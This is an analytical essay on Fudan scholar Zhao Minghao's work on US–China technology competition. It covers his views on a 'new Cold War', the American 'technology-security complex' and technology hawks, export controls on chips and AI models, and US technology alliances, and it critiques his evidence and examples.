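# Zhao Minghao on US–China technology rivalry and AI governance

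## Who Zhao Minghao is and whether he sees a new Cold War

Zhao Minghao (赵明昊) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who studies American strategy toward China. He is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai and deputy director of its Center for American Studies. Most of his work is about strategic competition, meaning long-term rivalry short of war between major powers in the economy, technology, military affairs and diplomacy. Since about 2020, a growing share of it has dealt with technology, including export controls, which are government rules that restrict the sale of listed goods (such as advanced chips), software or know-how to foreign buyers. He also comments briefly on artificial intelligence, as a scholar of diplomacy. His degrees are in art studies, diplomatic history, international relations and human rights law.

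Zhao is also a senior research fellow at Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS) and a non-resident fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). He has written two books. *Strategic Restraint: Is a New Type of Sino-US Relationship Possible?* came out in 2016. *The Belt and Road Initiative and America's Competitive Strategy toward China* deals with China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, and with the American response to it. (Suisheng Zhao, a political scientist in the United States, and Zhao Kejin of Tsinghua write on similar subjects and are different people.)

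Zhao is plainly an insider, so although his views are not the Chinese government's, he is unlikely to attack its policy in print. CISS, Tsinghua University, describes him as "frequently consulted by the Chinese government" and adds that his policy reports have informed the top leadership. The entry in IISS, Peking University's *Resident Fellows* has the same wording, so the two count as one source. Fudan University's *ZHAO Minghao* (2014), a profile that the university has since updated, says his readers have included members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of people at the top of the Communist Party. It also lists grants from the foreign ministry, the state planning agency and the army's Academy of Military Sciences, alongside one from Japan's Sumitomo Foundation. Until 2019 Zhao worked at the China Center for Contemporary World Studies, the in-house think tank of the Party's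 International Department. None of these biographies names a particular report, or a decision that followed from one, so they don't show how much influence he has had.

His journal articles deserve the most weight because he cites evidence in them that a reader can check. Fudan counts more than forty peer-reviewed articles and book chapters, most of them in Chinese. The state funds some of this work. For instance, the Xi Jinping Economic Thought Research Center funded Zhao and Chen (2026), a study of American policy on scientific talent.

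Zhao's columns in *Global Times*, *China Daily* and the online magazine *China-US Focus* are a different kind of source. After the summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in May 2026, Zhao (2026), in *New vision for stable, constructive ties*, told *China Daily* readers that China "has gained the upper hand" in a contest of openness and certainty. He cited several favourable figures, including a poll in which 27 percent of Americans held a favourable view of China. That was six points higher than the year before, but nearly three quarters of Americans still did not hold a favourable view. A column like this shows what Zhao will say in a state newspaper but is poor evidence about the United States. His forum remarks, such as *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (Zhao, 2026), matter mainly because they contain his proposals on AI.

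Zhao is at his frankest in *The Covid-19 Pandemic and the Intensification of US-China Strategic Competition* (Zhao, 2020), a July 2020 policy paper for IISS. Writing as "we", he advises China to use disputes among the United States, Europe and Japan over digital taxes, farm trade and climate to hinder an "anti-China" coalition. Two months earlier, his *China-US Focus* column, *Can China, U.S. Emerge Unscathed?* (Zhao, 2020), ended by asking both countries to speak and act with caution. The column doesn't contradict the policy paper, but it leaves out these tactics.

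### The 2019 article

In *Is a New Cold War Inevitable?* (2019), Zhao set out to explain to foreign readers how Chinese scholars and policy elites understood the rivalry. The article appeared in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, an English-language journal based at Tsinghua. It reviews opinion pieces and papers from leading Chinese academic journals, and has 91 footnotes. Zhao gives no rule for choosing the texts and does not count how many writers hold each view, so his claims about "most Chinese observers" rest on his own judgement. That judgement is probably well informed, since he had spent years in a Party think tank.

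Zhao counts three waves of debate. The first followed the 2008 financial crisis, which hurt the American economy and, in the view of many Chinese writers, the prestige of the American model. Yuan Peng, of the Beijing think tank CICIR, expected that Washington would now see China as "No. 2" rather than as one major power among several. The second wave began in 2010–2011, when the Obama administration announced its "pivot" to Asia and China overtook Japan as the world's second-largest economy. Trump's presidency set off the third, especially after his National Security Strategy labelled China a "revisionist power" in December 2017. Yuan had already warned of a new Cold War in 2010.

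Zhao then sorts explanations of the rivalry into four groups. The first is realist and starts from the narrowing power gap. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua argues that a dominant state and a rising one have "structural contradictions" that lead to competition. The second stresses how each side perceives the other. Liu Feng of Nankai University thinks that Americans overestimate China's capabilities, have lost confidence in themselves and therefore overreact in East Asia. The third points to ideology, and often to an American "Cold War mentality" about one-party rule. The fourth is a clash of policy agendas. Cui Liru, a former head of CICIR, blames Obama's pivot, while Yuan Peng concedes that China's activism in its neighbourhood could collide with American interests.

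Zhao reports that most Chinese analysts consider the power gap decisive, but he unfortunately does not test the explanations against one another, even though they point to different remedies. Talks cannot remove a power gap, so if that is the cause, the two governments can at best limit the damage. Talks would be much more useful if the cause is misperception.

The two countries compete first over the economy, which includes technology. Many Chinese analysts saw Trump's trade war as essentially a "technology war". Zhang Yuyan, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the American aim "confinement". He argued that China trades too much for Soviet-style containment to work, so the United States tries to stop it from moving up into advanced manufacturing. Zhao lists the instruments as stricter export controls, screening of Chinese investment and pressure on allies not to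 buy Chinese technology. The next field is the Western Pacific, where Hu Bo of Peking University saw a military balance forming near the first island chain, the line of islands off China's coast, and expected it to last ten to twenty years. Some scholars attach more importance to prestige and leadership, including the contest over institutions such as the China-initiated Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

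The recommendations ask something of both sides:

- Each government should adjust its strategic mindset, and China should practise restraint.
- They should agree on red lines and build a mechanism to reduce misreading.
- They should keep the two economies from decoupling. China's part is to lower barriers to American goods and investment and to reform its state-owned enterprises.
- In Asia they should reconcile the Belt and Road Initiative with the American Indo-Pacific strategy.
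- They should work together on global problems that lack agreed rules. The weaponisation of AI gets a single clause here.

Zhao's own views are hard to separate from those he reports. He names himself twice, in the third person as though he were another scholar in the sample, once asserting that Trump's grand strategy was "repressive retrenchment" and once that American strategists see what China regards as a development project as a threat to the regional order. Elsewhere his name appears only in the notes. For example, he writes that "Chinese analysts suggest" a format for bringing third countries into US–China cooperation, but the footnote cites only a paper of his own. He attributes much of the economic advice to no one, and the closing call for both countries to stay "strategically restrained" echoes the title of his first book. It seems fair to read these passages as his own views.

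The same goes for the most important passage on the Cold War, which Zhao attributes to "certain Chinese scholars" and supports with a 2018 paper of his own and one by another author. It concedes that great-power rivalry and ideological difference are common to both cases, and then lists where a "new Cold War" would differ from the old one:

- The Soviet Union and the United States belonged to separate international systems with no economic links, whereas today's powers share one system and depend on each other.
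- The old contest was chiefly military, and the new one is geo-economic.
- Capitalism against communism has given way to a struggle between development models, in which social media let each power reach into the other's politics.
- The camps have blurred, so that an economic partner can also be a security rival.
- The powers compete to control connections, on the internet and in outer space, more than to occupy territory.

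This account describes what kind of cold war it would be without settling whether there is one. Zhao never answers the question in his article's title with a plain yes or no. He finds instead that Chinese analysts are "not overly pessimistic".

That finding is weaker than it looks, because much of the evidence predates the post-2017 mood that the article describes. In the passage on prospects, the scholars Zhao names as optimists wrote between 2010 and 2014. He cites Zhu Feng for the view that a slide into a new Cold War is unlikely, but that paper was published in 2013. Later support comes from Tao Wenzhao, a senior researcher on the United States, who still thought in 2018 that the two countries could reach a new way of dealing with each other after an extended period. The evidence for pessimism is also dated. In *Is a China-US cold war inevitable?*, a *South China Morning Post* report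 on the article, Lee wrote that the academics Zhao surveyed had concluded that armed conflict "can by no means be ruled out". Zhao attributes that opinion only to Shi Yinhong of Renmin University, and the footnote cites a 2009 paper.

### A "technological cold war"

A year later Zhao was using a Cold War phrase himself. The IISS paper of July 2020 has a section headed "A 'Tech Cold War'", in which he accuses the United States of trying to drag its allies into one. Zhao (2020), in the journal article *The Covid-19 Pandemic and Intensification of U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, describes a "technology cold war" that the Trump administration was waging through tighter export controls and joint action with allies. Zhao (2025), in *Technology Hawks, National Security and the U.S. Strategic Competition against China*, writes that the United States has been intensifying its "technological cold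 war" and connects this with a group of American "technology hawks". He had already made this charge five years earlier, so if his language hardened, it did so between 2019 and 2020.

It was probably not a change of mind about the new Cold War. The phrase covers one field and describes something one government does to another, not a condition they share. In the July 2020 paper, Zhao attributes the claim that a new Cold War has already broken out to Republican members of Congress, and he warns China against the "confrontation trap" of the American hawks. He has since become more hopeful, if anything, about the relationship as a whole. In a December 2025 interview, summarised in China-US Focus' *The "Trump Opportunity"* (2025), he called Trump's second term a chance to stabilise relations. Zhao (2026), in *Low-Cost Hegemony*, expects "long-term rivalry, mutual balances, and selective engagement"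 and proposes "managed cooperation", while still predicting fiercer competition in technology. Others also see an improvement. Ang (2026), in *The U.S. should be 'more confident' and less worried about losing ground*, described a thaw that September, and in November Da Wei of Tsinghua said that ties had proved more resilient than many had expected, according to Yicai Global's *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says*.

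In a 2024 *Global Times* column, *美国对华地缘技术施压有增无减* ("US geotechnology pressure on China keeps growing"), Zhao reports an argument by Robert Atkinson, who heads an American technology think tank. Atkinson holds that the United States and the Soviet Union fought the Cold War mainly with military power, while the core of the present rivalry is economic strength, which technological leadership determines. If Atkinson is right, even a cold war limited to technology concerns the most important part of the rivalry.

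The phrase is also one-sided. In his May 2026 *China Daily* column, Zhao writes approvingly that China has strengthened its laws against foreign sanctions and its economic security system in areas such as rare earths, enlarging its "tool kit" for responding to American pressure. He would call these measures defensive, but American officials say the same of theirs. Anyone who counts American controls as acts of cold war needs a reason not to count China's as well.

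Wang Jisi of Peking University, whom Zhao cites repeatedly in the 2019 article, rejects the Cold War comparison. The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025) reports a talk in which Wang described a world of "two superpowers and many strong powers". The Cold War had two rival alliance blocs. Today, he argued, America's alliances are intact but weaker, China has few allies, and most countries are "multi-aligned", meaning they want good relations with both powers. But he also called American policy toward China containment, and put the chance of a military conflict between the two countries within ten years at 30 percent.

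Wang's argument and Zhao's phrase are partly compatible, since Wang describes how states line up and Zhao describes what one of them does. Both bear on the question of allies. In 2020 Zhao saw American officials building a trade bloc without China and recruiting Europe and India into a common front. If they had succeeded, two of the differences on his own list, the shared economy and the blurred camps, would have disappeared. Wang's multi-aligned states are a reason to doubt that this will happen, and Zhao himself noted in the same paper that Germany, France and Japan did not want to be tied to a policy of confrontation. Zhu Feng has not changed his mind either. Zhu and Ling (2025), in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0"), argue that America's allies have too little motive to join a coalition against China, and that the United States cannot sustain its present policy for long,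 let alone a "new Cold War".

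## How he explains US technology policy: officials, companies and investors

Zhao maintains that the United States is waging a "technological cold war". Since 2024 he has written a series of articles and columns about who in the United States wants one.

Zhao starts from geotechnology (地缘技术), his term for the interaction between technology and geopolitics, especially rivalry between major powers. *China-U.S. Rivalry Through a Tech Lens* (Zhao, 2024) gives it three dimensions. The first is national power. Zhao argues that a country's technological level has a "decisive influence" on its economic and military strength, so governments bring technology into their security planning and try to depend less on competitors for it. The Biden administration, for example, created a deputy national security adviser for cyberspace and emerging technologies. The second is the growing role of firms. Zhao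 draws on the idea of a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies are powers in their own right, from Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group. He cites Ukraine, where SpaceX's Starlink service and Planet Labs' satellite images affected the course of the fighting. The third is the building of alliances around technology.

This account is more a checklist than a theory. Zhao writes that technology helps great powers to rise and that their rivalry speeds up technological development. Both claims are surely true, but neither implies anything about which countries will clash or how badly. He is more informative on the role of firms, because he names people and organisations whose behaviour readers can check.

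### The technology-security complex

Zhao (2024), in *The Technology-Security Complex and US Strategy Toward China*, describes a network of US security agencies, technology firms, investors and think tanks, which he calls the technology-security complex (技术-安全复合体). He regards it as a new variant of the military-industrial complex, the alliance of armed forces and arms makers that President Eisenhower warned about in 1961. He has not quite settled how new it is. In January 2025 he called it "truly a different entity", but Zhao (2026), in *Geopolitical Rivalry, Technological Competition, and the Renewal of U.S. Military-Industrial Complex*, describes the old complex as renewing itself.

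Zhao argues, roughly, that once Washington decides it is in a great-power competition with technology at its core, its security agencies need artificial intelligence, satellites and data analysis, which commercial firms are often better at making. In his account, the firms and their investors earn money and gain political influence from this demand, which gives them a reason to sustain the sense of threat and press for harsher measures against China. Zhao implies this motive more than he argues for it. He comes closest in *Silicon soldiers of fortune* (Zhao, 2025), a *China Daily* column, where he writes that technology elites reap "substantial financial benefits" from talk of great-power conflict.

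The agencies supply contracts and access. The Pentagon works through its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The Army, Air Force and Space Force have projects with companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. SpaceX and Anduril, a newer defence contractor, belong to the same generation of suppliers as Palantir. The CIA's Transnational and Technology Mission Center looks for partners in business. The State Department also takes part, by using AI in its own work and organising allies.

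Congress supplies laws. Zhao singles out lawmakers with a background in technology, such as Senator Mark Warner, a former entrepreneur, and Senator Jacky Rosen, a former programmer who wants more money for hypersonic, space and autonomous weapons. He says little about what politicians get in return, apart from campaign money, such as the funding Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel gave to JD Vance's Senate race. Think tanks contribute expertise and arguments, and gain influence over officials. His examples include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and Robert Atkinson's Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which accuses China of "innovation mercantilism".

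People who move between these jobs connect the parties. Zhao (2025) gives several examples in *Dealing with the New Technology-Security Complex*. Jason Matheny handled technology and security at the White House before he took over the think tank RAND. Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, and joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman, had sat on the same board. Keith Krach left the State Department and co-founded an institute for "tech diplomacy" at Purdue University.

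None of these four became an investor, although investors have perhaps the clearest financial motive. Dai and Li's *Global Times* report, *美国“新军工”企业玩转军政商“旋转门”* ("America's 'new defence' firms work the revolving door"), cites a *New York Times* finding that retired officers and senior Pentagon officials used to join Lockheed Martin or Boeing, but many now become venture capitalists. Part of their profit then depends on whether the start-ups they back win military contracts or go public. A later example is Andreessen Horowitz's *Technology Is Security for America and Her Allies*, in which a former NSA and White House official announces a move to the venture capital firm after almost twenty years in government.

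### Technology hawks and the Hill and Valley Forum

Zhao's technology hawks are the members of the business, political and academic elites who want to defend American technological leadership by decoupling from China and curbing its progress. In the Chinese abstract of his 2025 article on them, he goes further than in the English one and says they would even try to set China's technology back. He distinguishes them from two older groups, economic hawks and ideological hawks, but does not define either in his columns. The labels suggest that economic hawks object mainly to China's trade practices and ideological hawks mainly to one-party rule. All three groups might support the same chip ban, but economic hawks could give it up for a good trade deal, while technology hawks presumably could not.

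Zhao's best example is Jacob Helberg, who made his career in Silicon Valley and sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Helberg co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings lawmakers together with technology executives and investors, and described it as "a coalition to win the second cold war with China". Trump then picked him as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment.

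The forum offers access to lawmakers. NonZero Newsletter describes a day-long meeting in the Capitol's visitor centre with more than forty panellists, ten of them members of Congress. It also reports that Helberg became a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive in August 2023, which neither of Zhao's columns mentions. This strengthens Zhao's case, because it shows that a prominent advocate of decoupling has a commercial tie to a firm that sells to the security agencies.

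It is harder to find a policy that resulted from all this. Zhao writes that Silicon Valley figures on the right pushed for legislation to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban the app unless its owner sold it, but Trump, whom several of these figures had supported, repeatedly delayed enforcement.

### Mistakes in his examples

Zhao twice lists the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) among the mechanisms that link firms to government. He places it "in Congress" in February 2024 and treats it as active in March 2025. But it was an independent commission, and it closed in October 2021 after three years, as Executive Gov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* had announced. According to the NSCAI, Congress and the executive branch both nominated its 15 members.

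Because of this mistake, he misses a good argument. The members named in NSCAI's *Final Report* include former Google head Eric Schmidt, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, and Matheny. By the commission's own count, more than 19 of its recommendations went into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. Executives helped to write advice that became law, which is much better evidence of influence than a conference. After the commission closed, Schmidt set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

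Zhao also gets some job titles wrong. In January 2025 he called Warner the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, a post Warner had just lost when Republicans took control of the Senate. He also called Palmer Luckey the chief executive of Anduril, which Luckey founded but does not run. He got both right in March. The January column also calls Atkinson the "chair" of his foundation, though he is its president. These errors don't affect the argument, but anyone reusing his examples should check them first.

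His use of bills is a bigger problem. Zhao cites the hundreds of China-related bills of recent years as a sign of the hawks' strength, but most bills in Congress never become law. One of his two examples of measures that restrict China's access to technology, the ENFORCE Act, would have extended export controls to AI models but had not passed when he wrote. The other, the CHIPS and Science Act, did pass, but it mainly subsidises chip factories in the United States.

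### Does the complex cause the policy?

In June 2024 Zhao said in the *Global Times* that the security agencies were coming to dominate technology competition with China. Seven months later he called the complex both a result of Washington's competitive strategy and "a driver of the securitization of its China policy". Both claims may be true, but the second needs evidence that American policy would have been milder without the firms and investors, which he does not provide.

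Shared interests and job moves do not show that companies and investors shape US technology policy, because officials might just as easily hire technology experts after choosing a policy as before. Similarly, Zhao's own move from a Party think tank to a university does not show that he shapes China's foreign policy.

The timing also fits poorly with Zhao's explanation. Cheung (2022), in *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance*, says Washington put China at the top of its list of threats in 2014, when the Pentagon announced a plan to restore its technological lead. Yet in 2022 Cheung still found the defence establishment isolated from much of the innovative commercial sector and doing most of its business with long-time contractors. If Cheung is right, the turn against China came well before the complex reached its present strength.

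Others explain the policy differently. Cai and Wang (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("America's 'warfare' strategy in technology competition with China"), trace it to the shrinking power gap, as China's economy grew from about 40 percent of the size of America's in 2010 to 64 percent in 2023. Cai is a professor in Zhao's centre, and in 2019 Zhao attributed this view to most Chinese analysts. It implies that an American government would have reacted even without Palantir. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024), in *Beyond Fusion*, offer a more immediate cause for the chip controls of 2022, which followed the discovery of American chip technology in a supercomputer built to develop hypersonic missiles for the Chinese army. Tobin worked on China at the National Security Council and then joined Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, so Zhao could treat her as another example of the revolving door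 and discount her account.

Scholars also disagree about the older military-industrial complex. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Where is the Military-Industrial Complex Now That We Really Need It?* points out that American defence spending fell from six percent of GDP in the 1980s to three percent in the late 1990s, and concludes that a permanent, powerful complex never existed. Marshall (2026), in *A Violent Convergence*, supports Zhao's view, arguing that think tanks and lobbyists guide much of US foreign policy, and complains that few academics study war this way. The spending figures are good evidence that arms makers can't keep budgets up once a threat has gone, but weaker evidence about periods when the threat is present and the argument is over how hard to respond. Firms and investors probably do push policy in a harsher direction then, so a modest version of Zhao's claim is still plausible.

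### China's military-civil fusion

China has its own programme for linking civilian technology with the armed forces, called military-civil fusion. Zhao does not mention it in either column or in the abstracts of his articles on the complex. This is a serious omission, because American officials cite the programme as a reason for restricting technology that also has civilian uses. Cai and Wang mention it, but only as an American complaint.

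Tobin and colleagues trace military-civil fusion to Hu Jintao, who called for it in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to direct it. Tobin and colleagues count the BeiDou satellite navigation system and China's shipyards among its successes, and stress that American firms, unlike Chinese ones, can choose whether to take part. Other assessments are more cautious. In testimony to the commission on which Helberg sat, Kania (2023) called fusion a "critical enabler" of China's military rise but doubted that it would ever be seamless. Cheung wrote in 2022 that it had not yet had much effect, and that China hoped to match the American level of integration within a decade or so. *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, published by The Strategy Bridge, also describes Chinese planners adapting American practice.

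The best figures come from CSET, one of the think tanks in Zhao's complex, though it took them from the Chinese army's own contract notices. It collected 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024 and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three quarters of these were firms that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but state-owned companies and defence-linked institutes still held eleven of the top fifteen places. CSET could not tell whether the fusion policy had brought the private firms into military contracting.

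China also has technology companies that earn money from military rivalry. Cheung's framework accounts for this better than Zhao's. It treats both countries as "techno-security states", which respond to perceived threats and to domestic coalitions that favour more security spending. The Chinese state relies mainly on control and penalties, while the American state relies mainly on incentives. If fear of China is good for Anduril, fear of the United States should be good for Anduril's Chinese counterparts, and each country's purchases help justify the other's.

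A Chinese scholar can publish the comparison, at least if it favors China. An essay published by Peking University compares the US and Chinese complexes and argues that the Party's supervision keeps the Chinese one working for public safety instead of private profit. That claim is hard to accept given the 764 contracts.

### The forecast for Trump's second term

Early in 2025 Zhao predicted that technology hawks would gain influence under Trump, that pressure on Chinese technology might increase, and that government and corporate power would fuse faster. Chatham House had already predicted in *Silicon Valley's national security pivot will only accelerate* (2024) that Elon Musk's rise would draw the technology industry and the Pentagon together, adding that Silicon Valley had military roots from the start. Fang, in *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, describes an industry that once promised convenience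 and now embraces defence work.

The ties did grow, but they also led to an open dispute. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Han (2026), in *AI's Red Lines Tested in Anthropic's Showdown With the Pentagon*, recounts what followed. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit use for "all legal purposes" or lose its government business and be labelled a "supply chain risk". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused, and OpenAI signed a deal to replace it. Anthropic sued in March (Associated Press, *Anthropic sues Trump administration seeking to undo supply chain risk designation*, 2026).

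The dispute is hard to fit into a story of merging interests. As Zhao would expect, the Pentagon wanted the technology badly enough to threaten its supplier, and a competitor was ready to step in. But the administration punished Amodei's company even though he has long argued for strict chip controls on China, which puts him close to Zhao's definition of a technology hawk. Other investors and executives took the government's side. In *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind* (Hoffman, 2026), David Ulevitch, who runs a16z's fund for companies that serve the national interest, says he could not imagine putting himself in Amodei's position.

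Zhao's prediction about pressure on China has been less accurate, at least on chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had wanted the sales, but technology hawks had opposed them. Zhao's January column mentions Nvidia as a company that the White House told to obey its export rules. He could have concluded from this that technology firms don't all have the same interests, since a chip maker with Chinese customers loses money from the policies that help Palantir and Anduril.

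Zhao has adjusted his view somewhat. In early 2026 he found the language on China in Trump's new National Security Strategy "relatively more measured" than in earlier ones, though he still expected technological competition to intensify. According to a forum summary in May, he predicted deeper links between the technology sector and policymakers "during a potential 'Trump 2.0' administration". That administration was already well into its second year, so the line may come from an older text.

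Zhang Monan, of the Beijing think tank CCIEE, presents a narrower version of the idea in an April 2026 article for China-US Focus. Zhang describes a "tech-political complex" between Silicon Valley's right wing and the Trump administration. This fits the Anthropic dispute better, since an alliance with one political faction has no reason to protect every company that is tough on China. But it fits the chip sales no better, because Zhang also expects the alliance to push for technological blockades.

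## His reading of export controls and technology alliances

Zhao bases his view of where American export controls are heading largely on one remark by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In his February 2024 column on geotechnology, Zhao reports Sullivan as saying that the United States should widen its technological lead over competitors as much as possible, rather than just maintain it. Zhao calls this a significant change in American strategic thinking. He infers that Washington will further obstruct Chinese research and may even try to reverse some of China's progress.

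Sullivan made the remark in September 2022, at a conference run by the Special Competitive Studies Project. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

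Zhao gets the direction right, since a government that stops aiming for a fixed lead and also blocks its competitor presumably expects the gap to grow. But he extends Sullivan's statement about certain technologies to technology in general. His June 2024 *Global Times* column puts this loose paraphrase in quotation marks, so Chinese readers will probably take it for Sullivan's own words.

The prediction was also fairly safe. By February 2024 the chip controls were sixteen months old, and Washington had already tightened them once. It had also reversed some Chinese progress. The first Trump administration cut the telecoms company Huawei off from advanced chips made with American technology, and Huawei's smartphone sales collapsed. They recovered after 2023, when the company released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*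 (2026), an interview with Zhao's colleague Cai Cuihong, opens by dating the American campaign from the blacklisting of Huawei. On that view, the policy was already three years old when Sullivan described it.

### The American case for narrow controls

The Biden administration called its policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict restrictions on a narrow set of technologies. In a speech at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, Sullivan described the chip controls as "tailored measures" based on national security and denied that they amounted to a "technology blockade". The main argument for them was military: advanced chips can run the simulations used to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the Chinese army's hypersonic supercomputer was an example. Zhao does not present this argument in either of his 2024 columns, so his readers cannot judge it.

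CSIS's *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, a translation of a paper by two Chinese economists, takes three criteria for judging what belongs in the "small yard" of restricted technologies from Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy. The technology should have close military uses, China should be relatively short of it, and the United States should be at the cutting edge. Advanced AI chips plainly met the last two criteria in 2022. The military criterion is harder to apply because the same chips can be used to simulate warheads and to train shopping assistants.

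American officials, too, sometimes went beyond the military argument. Dohmen (2024), in *Assessing China's AI development and forecasting its future tech priorities*, quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the American lead in AI and chip design: "We cannot let them catch up." Writing for American policymakers, Dohmen describes slowing China's progress in advanced chips as a key part of US strategy. This is good evidence for Zhao's reading, since neither Raimondo nor Dohmen had reason to make American policy look more hostile than it is.

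The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than either government admits. Sullivan's "small yard" and Zhao's claim that the controls restrict much more than weapons can both be true, because a short list of controlled products can still affect the many industries that depend on computing power.

### From chips to AI models, investment and research

In the two 2024 columns, Zhao is more interested in how pressure spreads from one field to another, and he names no chip or particular chip rule. In June 2024 he warned that the Biden administration was considering export controls on large AI models and that Congress was advancing the ENFORCE Act. The bill would have given the Commerce Department clear authority to restrict exports of AI systems and to stop Americans from helping foreigners develop systems that threaten US security.

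The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but it never received a vote in the full House and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Biden administration still issued the first rule controlling exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models in its last days. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, in May 2025. So Zhao was right that officials wanted to extend controls to models, but he chose a poor example.

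Zhao doesn't explain why restrictions in one field should lead to restrictions in the next, but the economists whom CSIS translated offer a mechanism. Two American laws, one on exports and one on foreign investment, use matching definitions of sensitive technology, so an addition to the export list also widens the investment review. Another rule treats giving controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", which brings laboratories and universities into the same system. Later controls also restricted American investment in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies.

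Zhao returned to the subject of research exchange in a July 2026 paper with Chen Yutong, a graduate student at Fudan. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026), a *South China Morning Post* report on the paper, describes a rivalry that began with trade disputes and now affects the movement of scientists. According to the report, many US-trained Chinese scientists left America because of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against suspected theft of trade secrets that began in 2018. Chinese student numbers in the United States fell 29 percent, from 372,532 in 2019–20 to 265,919 in 2024–25.

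American policy probably explains part of that drop, but the peak year was also the last before the pandemic closed borders. The number of Americans studying in China fell much further, from about 11,000 in 2019 to under 2,000, and Washington's suspicion of Chinese scientists can't fully explain that. Zhao and Chen propose continuous dialogue, clearly defined boundaries and narrower areas of collaboration. Their proposal is surprisingly close to a "small yard", since they concede that some research should be off limits.

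### Alliances: small yards connected

The controls work only if China cannot buy the same goods elsewhere, so Zhao gives a lot of attention to allies. He describes American technology alliances as "multilayered" and "modularized" but defines neither word. He seems to mean that Washington works through many overlapping groups, each with its own members and subjects, rather than through one large alliance.

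In Zhao's account, alliance members share intelligence and coordinate their industrial policy, export controls, investment screening and scientific exchanges. They also fund joint research, so that buyers have "alternative options" to a competitor's products and the competitor loses market share. Members set technical standards too, and Zhao accuses Western countries of trying to consolidate their control over standards bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission so that the rules for AI reflect "so-called democratic values". In June 2024 he summed up the aim as 小院相通、高墙相连, roughly "small yards connected, high walls joined", meaning that technology would move easily among the allies while their separate restrictions formed a single barrier against China.

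Zhao's main examples are two security groupings that have taken on technology work. The Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India) set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies in 2021. AUKUS began that year as a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second part covers AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons. Zhao writes that Washington uses such technologies as "glue" for its geopolitical camps. He also cites a bill in Congress on AI cooperation among the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The bill, which did not pass as a separate law, would have required the Pentagon to set up a working group with the other four countries.

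The Quad and AUKUS are odd examples, because neither decides what China can buy. The Netherlands and Japan matter far more, since their companies make chip-manufacturing machines that China cannot yet replace. Both countries restricted exports of such machines in 2023 after American pressure. Zhao uses this in neither column, though it is the best evidence that the US and its allies are coordinating their technology restrictions.

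But the controls and alliances still have gaps. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The bill suggests that the allies did not already agree. The economists in the CSIS translation expected such disagreement, arguing that allies differ over how fast and how far to go, and advised Beijing to improve its relations with them. The Quad has had problems too. India was due to host its leaders in 2025, but the summit did not take place that year, after Trump imposed 50 percent tariffs on Indian goods.

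By 2026 Zhao was paying more attention to what the United States offers its allies. In remarks to the Shanghai Forum that May, he said Washington was promoting a "full-stack AI ecosystem" among them, meaning American chips, data centres, models and applications sold as a package. He also said it was advancing its plans through "multilateral mechanisms such as the 'Technology Prosperity Deal'".

These deals are bilateral, so Zhao's word "modular" arguably suits them better than his word "multilateral". The United States signed separate memoranda on joint work in AI, quantum technology and other fields with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea a month later. With separate deals, each partner also has to bargain alone. In December 2025 Washington suspended work on the British deal because of disagreements over trade.

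China makes a rival offer. In the same remarks, Zhao mentions Chinese AI data centres in East Africa and Southeast Asia, and an open-source model ecosystem. Many countries may want both the American and Chinese offers. Zhang (2026), writing from Sydney, warns that countries such as Australia may have to work with both systems at once, each with its own standards and rules. That would be expensive, but these countries would not be cut off from either system.

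### The Manus case

In 2026 Zhao also wrote a commentary on the lessons of the Manus case. Tsinghua's CISS gives it a title that begins "The US Steps Up Its AI Competition with China", which puts American pressure first, although the Chinese government cancelled the deal.

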